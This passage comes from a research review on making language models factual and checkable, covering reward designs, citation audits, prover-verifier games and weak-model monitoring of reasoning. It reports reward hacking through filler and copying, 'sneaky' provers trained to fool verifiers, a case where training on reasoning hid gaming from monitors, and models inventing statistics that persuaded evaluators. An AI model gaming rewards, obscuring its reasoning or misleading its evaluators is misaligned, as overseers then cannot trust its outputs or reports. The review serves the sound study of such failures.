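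Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, but the judge, GPT-4o, preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding the relevance term reduced the gain in precision only slightly, to 23.1 points, and increased the win rate to 54.4%.

The model rewarded for detail but not relevance had the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. A developer who looked only at precision and the number of supported claims would have chosen this model.

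When the reward for detail was too large (λ = 0.1), the model made 88% more supported claims than the original, but its win rate fell to 45.7% despite the relevance term. The weights suggest that the model could gain more from a long list of safe facts than from a better answer. If the logarithm is natural, tripling 1 + F adds 0.11 to the reward, while winning the comparison adds only 0.1 (μ was 0.1 in every run with a relevance term).

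No person checked these results. Chen and colleagues ran VeriScore with different models in training and in the final evaluation, so the trained model is less likely to have merely learned one checker's quirks. But both versions of VeriScore give credit for irrelevant claims, so changing the model does not protect against padding. The win rates are better evidence of whether the trained model padded its answers.

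### Reproducing five methods

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method and four others, all of which use post-training to make models more factual.

| Method | What training favours |
|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with higher factual precision than others to the same question |
| FactAlign | Answers and single sentences that do well in a SAFE fact check |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, and refusals over wrong answers |
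| FactGRPO | The reward of Chen and colleagues |
| FAITH | Short answers that match an estimate of what the model knows |

Amatya and colleagues first repeated each method in its original setting, and none of the published results held up completely. For example, FLAME did make biographies more accurate, but they could not confirm that its answers stayed as helpful. They then trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters by all five methods and scored the results with VeriScore. They used a language model to label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the question. The table shows average factual precision, first with credit for every supported claim and then with credit only for the relevant ones.

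| Model | Biographies | Biographies, relevant claims | Other factual requests | Other factual requests, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

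FAITH came first on biographies because its answers were about three words long and contained an average of 0.4 supported claims. On the other requests, most of its answers contained no claims and counted as zero. Leaving those answers out would have raised its precision from 10.1% to 78.1%, so whether FAITH looks like the worst method or the best depends on an arbitrary scoring rule.

When only relevant claims were counted, FactGRPO raised the original model's F₁@K on biographies from 32.5% to 34.2% with K set to 20. Apart from FAITH's very short answers, this was the only significant improvement, and it was not significant with K set to 23.

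The result does not refute Chen and colleagues, because Amatya and colleagues ran about a tenth of the published training steps, adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and trained each method only once.

### How much of the text was filler

Amatya and colleagues call supported but irrelevant claims "filler". For each method that produced long answers, between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies contained filler. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, an early FactGRPO model wrote that it knew nothing about him, then explained what garden designers do. The precision term of its reward was 0.93 out of 1.

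The FactGRPO reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer, and Amatya and colleagues conclude that it encourages filler. But their results do not show that training with this reward made filler more common in general. Removing credit for irrelevant claims lowered the original model's score on biographies by 6.8 points and the FactGRPO model's by only 4.1. On the other requests, the FactGRPO model lost more, 15.3 points compared with 12.7. The original model already wrote plenty of filler, and the training run was short, perhaps too short to change that much.

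When developers select text for a pretraining corpus, the filler a model produces before reinforcement learning matters more than whether reinforcement learning increases it. If a developer generates synthetic text and keeps the answers with the highest precision, some of the candidates would already be padded.

### Checking the checker by hand

To test VeriScore, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing its labels. Both judged that 24 of these were not really claims. Where the two agreed on whether the search results supported a claim, VeriScore's label matched theirs 84% of the time. It was correct for 97% of the claims it labelled supported but only 65% of those it labelled unsupported.

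VeriScore therefore seems to underestimate precision. If these rates held for all the original model's biographies, its true precision would be about

0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35 = 0.57,

instead of 35.1%. This is only a rough guide, because the sample deliberately contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and of relevant and irrelevant ones. The two annotators also disagreed with each other on 22% of the claims.

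The relevance labels had a similar weakness. They were right for 99% of the claims the model kept as relevant, but for only 55% of those it removed. Filler therefore probably has a smaller effect than the table shows.

A corpus filter that made these errors would reject many good claims, though few of the claims it accepted would be unsupported. The good claims it rejected may well be about obscure facts, for which searches return little evidence. The filter would then favour well-known facts even if almost every claim it accepted was supported.

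Amatya and colleagues tested the effect of the evidence source directly by checking the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that gave long answers, because the articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. FLAME and FactGRPO, which had scored slightly below the original model with web search, now scored above it, significantly so for FactGRPO. The answers were the same in both checks, so whether the training appeared to have worked depended on the source.

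The study also suggests that training text can matter more than the reward. FAITH first fine-tunes the model on short answers, which cut its biographies from an average of 274 words to 3, and they stayed at that length after reinforcement learning. For the other methods with a fine-tuning stage, the later training changed precision and F₁@K by less than three points. If selected pretraining text influences form similarly, a corpus of short, safe statements could produce short, safe answers without any reward for them.

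### Copying the source

When a model has source passages in its input, it can get a high score by copying them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of sentences in an answer that the passages support. In human labels for an existing set of answers, 12.2% of the sentences that models had written themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. If s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that pass the check, and ρ is the share of an answer that is copied, then

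reward = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a).

For example, if 98% of copied sentences and 90% of the model's own sentences pass the fact check, an answer copied in full averages 98% and one with no copying averages 90%. Copying more can therefore raise the reward without making the model's own sentences more reliable.

Pham and colleagues post-trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on this reward and tried several ways to prevent copying. The table shows results on ASQA questions. An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the text.

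| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for departing from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
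| Direct preference optimisation | 94.6% | 53.4% | 55.7 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Plain reinforcement learning produced an almost perfect score and answers of about 14 words, mostly copied. Both penalties limited copying, but the model then refused more often and wrote more empty sentences. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a related result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which describes a small run that trained directly on a model's written reasoning. During that run, terms related to gaming the reward became 61% less frequent, while signs of such gaming in the solutions rose by 26%.

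Direct preference optimisation is closest to corpus selection, because the model learns from answers that the researchers collected and ranked in advance. Copying rose from 38.8% to 53.4% with this method. It still rose to 44.9% when Pham and colleagues used only pairs in which both answers copied about equally. Matching selected and rejected texts on one visible feature may therefore not be enough to remove a bias towards that feature.

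### Giving credit only for the model's own sentences

Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives a sentence credit only if it passes three tests. Less than half of its words may come from copied stretches of at least five words. The checker must not accept it from the question alone. And the checker must give it a probability p above one-half of being supported by the passages. The credit is then

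1 − ln p / ln 0.5,

which is 0.26 for a probability of 0.6 and 0.85 for 0.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward every sentence of a good answer equally, including the copied and empty ones. The new method instead compares each sentence with all the sentences in eight answers to the same question, and makes those with above-average credit more likely.

Pham and colleagues tested the method on four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. They used other checkers for the evaluation. In the median case, the share of self-written sentences without support fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by 46%. The models also copied less than before in all 20 combinations of model and question set.

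A version of MiniCheck counted the supported sentences. MiniCheck is one of the programs whose scores Ramprasad and Wallace inflated by adding empty phrases, so the human check is important. On 250 questions, annotators found 24.8% of the trained Llama 3.1 model's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% for the original.

The gain did not reduce overall quality. Two judge models rated the answers about equal to the original models' answers, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. The judges also preferred these answers in about 56% of comparisons with answers from reinforcement learning on the plain reward with the penalty for departing from the original model. That method had the higher average reward, 92.7% compared with 90.6%, so the plain reward ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

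One weakness of the method is that it counts a close paraphrase of the source as the model's own sentence. Another is that it does not reward refusals, so the trained models refused less often, even when the passages did not contain an answer. In those cases, a judge preferred the original models' refusals.

Authored-Sentence Credit gives no credit for copied sentences, so it also discourages quotations that can help readers. An exact copy is easy to find in its source, which is why Quote-Tuning trains a model to quote more. A developer who wants quotations can keep the plain reward but has to make sure the quotations answer the question. The same choice arises when a developer generates synthetic text from source passages and keeps only what a checker supports, because copied sentences pass most easily.

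## Checkable answers compared with fluent and accurate ones

Copied sentences are easy to support, but they may not make a useful answer. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this conflict when they audited four search engines in early 2023. Annotators rated each answer's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 5 before checking its citations. The ratings averaged 4.48 for fluency and 4.50 for usefulness, although citations fully supported only about half of the sentences.

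| Search engine | Usefulness | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Across the engines, usefulness and citation precision were correlated at −0.96. This is very little evidence because it rests on four averages, and the correlation weakens to −0.78 without Bing Chat. The engines also differed in many other ways, so the audit does not show that better citations make any particular answer seem less useful.

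Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to copying. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so its sentences were supported but did not answer the question. Pham and colleagues' models later also copied more when a reward favoured supported sentences. In 2019, Massarelli and colleagues had found that more verifiable text tended to be more repetitive.

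Newer audits still find many bad citations. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across search engines and deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from two other tests. In one, scores ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, the best system scored 65%. These tests use different questions and definitions, so they cannot show how much citations have improved since 2023.

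*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that factual accuracy fell as agents searched more, even though the links still worked and the cited pages stayed on topic. A reader who only glanced at the sources would not notice the decline.

### A score for explanations

A reader checking a mathematical answer usually relies on the model's explanation, which may expose a mistake or make a wrong answer more convincing. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures whether explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

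A reader first judges an answer without its explanation. This verdict shows how hard the answer is to judge unaided, and it sorts the answers into four groups: right answers that the reader accepted, right answers that the reader rejected, and the same two groups for wrong answers. A reader then judges each answer with its explanation. If v₁ to v₄ are the shares of correct verdicts in the four groups at this second stage, then

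balanced score = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a reader accepts every answer. The reader's verdicts are correct 90% of the time, but the balanced score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Rejecting every answer also scores 0.5, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 on average. The following invented example compares this reader with a more careful one on 100 answers.

| Answer | Verdict without the explanation | Number of answers | Correct verdicts, accepting everything | Correct verdicts, careful reader |
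|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Right | Rejected | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| All | | 100 | 90 | 89 |

The careful reader makes one more mistake overall but catches six of the ten wrong answers, and has a balanced score of (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.71. Equal weights make a group of five answers count as much as a group of 80, so the score is noisy when a model makes few errors.

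### Students and judge models as readers

Zhu and colleagues mostly used three small commercial models as readers. To test whether these models judge answers as people do, they recruited 19 undergraduates and chose 40 answers, half of them correct, to competition problems from MATH-500. Each student judged eight answers without explanations and eight others with them.

| Reader | Correct verdicts, answer only | Correct verdicts, with explanation |
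|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Judge models, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Judge models, after reasoning | 85.0% | 90.8% |

The explanations did not help the students. Their accuracy fell slightly, but with 152 verdicts in each condition the difference could easily be chance. The judge models' rise from 55.0% to 84.8% exaggerates how much explanations help them. Zhu and colleagues chose the answers so that immediate verdicts without explanations were wrong for half of them, which made a starting figure near 50% almost inevitable.

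In the main experiments, the judge models could reason before giving a verdict when they saw only the answer, but had to give a verdict immediately when they saw the explanation. These settings best matched the students' verdicts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the students was 0.48 and 0.50. This is moderate by common standards, though Zhu and colleagues call it high. The students judged only mathematics, so nobody knows how well the models stand in for people on factual questions.

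### Does better training make errors easier to find?

Zhu and colleagues followed two models, Tulu 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (7 billion), from the end of pretraining through post-training. The table averages their published results over both models and four tests, two of mathematics and two of general knowledge. The middle columns give the average score for the two groups of right answers and the two groups of wrong ones.

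| Stage | Model's accuracy | Correct verdicts on right answers | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 26% | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 44% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| After direct preference optimisation | 53% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Final model | 54% | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The balanced score rose between the pretrained and final versions of both models on all four tests, although the paper describes it as changing little. Nearly all of the gain came from readers rejecting right answers less often. This may be because pretrained models write untidy answers that look wrong even when they are right. Readers caught wrong answers about as often in the final versions as in the pretrained ones, although the models' accuracy had doubled.

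Direct preference optimisation made some errors harder to find. Judges first saw Tulu's answers to GSM8K's grade-school maths problems without explanations. When they then saw the explanations, they caught 71.7% of the wrong answers they had initially accepted from the model without preference optimisation, and 60.2% of those from the model with it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

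They also compared seven finished models. The table gives the results for mathematics.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K balanced score | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 32.9% | 0.765 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 46.5% | 0.764 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 48.8% | 0.782 |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 78.7% | 0.765 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 98.5% | 0.567 |
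| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 90.3% | 0.833 |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 98.0% | 0.516 |

More accurate models tended to have lower balanced scores, mainly because judges accepted their wrong answers. Llama 4 Maverick was a clear exception on MATH-500, with the best balanced score and an accuracy of 90.3%.

The tendency may not mean that stronger models explain themselves worse. DeepSeek-V3 got only about 3 in 200 MATH-500 answers wrong, and these probably came from the hardest problems, where any explanation is difficult to judge. In some cases the answer key may be wrong, so a judge who accepts a "wrong" answer may be right. A fairer comparison would use only questions that both models got wrong. Small differences in score may also be unreliable, because the paper gives three balanced scores between 0.757 and 0.839 for what appears to be the same Tulu model on GSM8K.

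### Rewriting explanations with outside information

Rewriting explanations to make them easier to follow did not reliably help readers catch errors in a study by Zhu and colleagues. They had Tulu rewrite them in numbered steps, in a more formal style or in fewer words, without changing the final answers. All three styles lowered the balanced score on GSM8K for every model they tested, by up to 0.08. The effects on other tests were small and mixed.

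Adding expressions of doubt also did little. Zhu and colleagues ranked the answers by the model's own confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain. If confidence were a good guide to errors, this should have worked best when they rewrote only some of the answers. But in most cases rewriting all of them or none worked best, and the gain was usually below 0.02.

Two other methods worked. In one, reflect-and-rephrase, Tulu compares an answer with several alternative answers to the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the explanation to point out doubtful steps. This raised the balanced score for all three models on both mathematics tests, by 0.024 to 0.083. Judges caught more wrong answers but sometimes became too suspicious of right ones. For Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, scores for the two groups of wrong answers rose by about 11 points each, while scores for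 the two groups of right answers fell by 5.0 and 1.9 points.

Reflect-and-rephrase was unreliable on factual questions, where its effect ranged from −0.069 to +0.036. Alternative answers can expose an inconsistent calculation, but they help little if the model doesn't know the fact. For these questions, Zhu and colleagues used oracle-rephrase, in which Tulu lists the claims in an explanation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges each one, and Tulu inserts a note wherever Claude found an error or could not verify the claim. This raised the balanced score by 0.026 to 0.086.

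A note that a claim is false nearly gives the reader the verdict, so oracle-rephrase mostly shows the value of a second opinion from a stronger model. A user with access to that model could just ask it to check the answer.

Developers could apply either method to synthetic training text to try to teach a model to point out its own doubtful steps. Zhu and colleagues did not try this. A model trained on such text but unable to compare answers or consult a stronger model might learn only the style and express doubt about the wrong steps.

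### Training against a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues instead made checkability part of the training objective. They used a prover-verifier game, in which a strong model, the prover, writes solutions and a weaker one, the verifier, scores them. The goal is completeness, meaning that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and soundness, meaning that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even one written to fool it.

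For the verifier to be sound, training must also produce incorrect solutions designed to deceive it. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues first train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of both from earlier provers. They then train the prover by reinforcement learning on other problems. An instruction randomly assigns the prover either a helpful role, in which it should write correct, convincing solutions, or a sneaky role, in which it should write incorrect, convincing ones. Both models start each round from their original parameters, so only the verifier's training data changes, with the latest attempts to fool it added each time.

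The reward depends on how convincing a solution is compared with others to the same problem. Let V′ be its verifier score minus the average. Then

- reward = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role,
- reward = −V′ if V′ > 0 and it does not,
- reward = −1 if V′ ≤ 0.

Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Subtracting the average, 0.5, gives V′ values of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the first solution is correct and the second is wrong, their rewards are 1.5 and −0.5. The other two each get −1 even if they are correct. A correct but unconvincing solution can therefore get a lower reward than a fairly convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues found that this reward worked better in practice than one that put correctness first.

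Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correct answers, solutions grew longer, and the model began solving each problem in several ways. Later its text became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were right. When training used the game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct.

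The solutions were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the legible solutions and 80% for the others. The size of the tax is uncertain because Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

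The method also requires the verifier to be smaller than the prover by the right amount. It worked with verifiers pretrained with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Training was unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than that range, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. These experiments all used grade-school problems with known answers. Disputed historical claims have no answer key from which the verifier could learn which solutions are correct.

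### Solving first and explaining afterwards

The tax may arise because the model needs its written reasoning to find the answer, while the reader needs the same text to check it. Kim and Lee assign these jobs to different models. They first train a solver only for correctness. A second model, the translator, then rewrites each solution for the verifier and must keep the solver's final answer.

They also change the definition so that completeness requires only that the verifier accept the solution whenever its answer is correct. A model can therefore be checkable without always being right. As in the original game, a sneaky translator is still trained to get the verifier to accept wrong answers.

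Kim and Lee used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion for the verifier. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so this method avoids the loss of accuracy almost by design. The comparison with the ordinary game is less conclusive because the model in that game had to write a clear solution without first working through the problem. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may explain much of its low score.

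No people judged the translations, so it is unclear whether they are easy to check. One of the printed examples gives reason for doubt. The problem is to find the total number of books a library lent over two days, given that it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the translator calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer as 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes almost the same steps and gives 126. To see that the first answer is right and the second is wrong, a reader has to notice that the problem requires a total and do the missing addition. The translator's version before training was wordier but included that step.

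Rewriting can also misrepresent how the solver reached its answer. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right, as long as the new explanation is valid, but someone investigating why the solver makes certain mistakes would need the original reasoning.

### Human approval and its disputed evidence

Many developers train models on human preferences, which could reward answers for looking right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then train the language model to score well on it.

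In one task, the model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Wen and colleagues tried one reward model built from ratings of similar arguments and another built from general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second task, programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had tended to write only a few simple tests. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

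| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers, and in one case it invented economic statistics that an evaluator found persuasive. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though the evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and wrote slightly more tests.

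These results are in serious dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original conclusion. They do not question the general argument that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

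The evaluators' verdicts are still evidence that people under time pressure can approve wrong answers more often even when overall accuracy hasn't changed. But they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and the percentages in the table are not reliable estimates of its size.

### Whether weaker models can use the reasoning

Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, and a developer may want a cheaper model to check them for mistakes. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tests how useful such notes are to weaker models, using 84,396 sets of notes collected from 12 open models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles.

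They give a weak model the problem and the first part of the notes, and have it finish the solution. The two main weak models have 1 and 3.8 billion parameters. If μ(x) is their accuracy after reading the first x% of the steps, then

transfer utility = average of μ(x) over all values of x.

A high score means the notes start helping early. The researchers used only correct notes for this measurement, so it shows whether a weaker model can build on good reasoning, not whether it can spot bad reasoning.

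The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked eleventh of twelve in transfer utility. OpenReasoning-32B solved 58% and ranked second. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but the correlation calculated from the models' overall rankings is only about −0.17. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the four most accurate models and ranked first and third in transfer utility, so high accuracy evidently doesn't prevent a model from writing notes that weaker models can use.

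Length is part of the explanation. Longer notes tended to be more useful, with a correlation of 0.68, presumably because they skip fewer steps. Gemma-3-12B's notes averaged 686 tokens and OpenReasoning-32B's averaged 5,716. People may find the shorter notes far easier to read, so a format that works well for a weak model may work badly for a human reader, though the experiments had no human participants.

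Roytburg and colleagues then tested error detection directly by having weak models judge whether complete notes led to a right or wrong answer. In mathematics, the weak models wrongly flagged fewer notes as erroneous when the notes came from a model with high transfer utility. The rank correlation between transfer utility and the share of flags that were correct was 0.90 for errors the researchers had inserted and 0.87 for the models' own errors. Controlling for length reduced the second correlation to 0.48.

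For logic puzzles with inserted errors, high transfer utility was again associated with fewer false accusations, but not with catching more of the errors. In science, the relationship disappeared or reversed after controlling for length. A weak model can redo a calculation from the notes, but checking a claim about chemistry may require knowledge it doesn't have. Zhu and colleagues found the same limit. Comparing alternative answers helped with mathematics but not with factual questions.

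Results for GPT-OSS-120B show why tests need natural errors as well as artificial ones. On a scale that combines false accusations and missed errors, the main weak monitor scored 0.83 on GPT-OSS-120B's notes with inserted errors and 0.47 on the model's own mistakes. The monitor scored 0.63 on the natural mistakes of GPT-OSS-20B, which is smaller and less accurate. Comparing the two models is not entirely fair, because a stronger model's mistakes may come from harder problems.

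Ordinary reward models would do little to encourage useful notes. Among problems that all 12 models solved, scores from three reward models barely correlated with transfer utility.

### Readable reasoning and the pretrained model

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason to expect a conflict between readability and accuracy. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program rewards correct final answers and ignores the reasoning before them. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the expected divergence

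Σ P(z, y | x) ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)],

where P is the distribution of human writing and π that of the model, for reasoning z and answer y to a problem x. They prove that any fixed limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because its definition of drift includes giving better answers than people do. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly as they do but gives the wrong answer only 1% of the time. The drift in its answers alone is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) = 0.14. If the model errs once in a million answers, the drift is 1.06, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The reasoning could remain readable throughout. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift may lie entirely in the answers, but argue that the reasoning would then no longer mean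 what it used to.

Their experiments suggest that what a model can do after pretraining also matters. They trained three pretrained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, either by RLVR or by fine-tuning on written solutions. Small assistant models then tried to guess each model's final answer from part of its reasoning, without seeing the question. Guessing the answer was harder after RLVR than after fine-tuning for Llama and Gemma, but there was almost no difference for Qwen.

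Before RLVR, Qwen already produced the right answer for about 61% of problems, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma, although it often kept writing after giving the answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that RLVR mostly drew out reasoning Qwen already had, while the other two had to develop something new and drifted in the process. If so, pretraining on more worked solutions might keep later reasoning readable. But the models differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining data, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the data.

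Kirchner and colleagues lightly fine-tuned their starting model on mathematical text that included human-written proofs and derivations, and contractors found its solutions easy to judge. This may be another hint that training text affects how easily people can check a model's answers. However, the contractors did not judge a matching model trained on different text, so the reason its solutions were easy to judge is unknown.

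None of these studies changed only the pretraining mixture and measured how well readers found errors. They changed the training objective or the presentation, or compared models that differed in many ways. The comparison suggested earlier for code would also work for other mixtures, if the models had the same post-training and readers judged explanations for questions that every model got wrong. It would need many readers, because an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% in the share of errors caught, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 1,250 independent verdicts on wrong answers for each model. Zhu and colleagues' students gave 152 verdicts on answers with explanations, counting both right and wrong answers.
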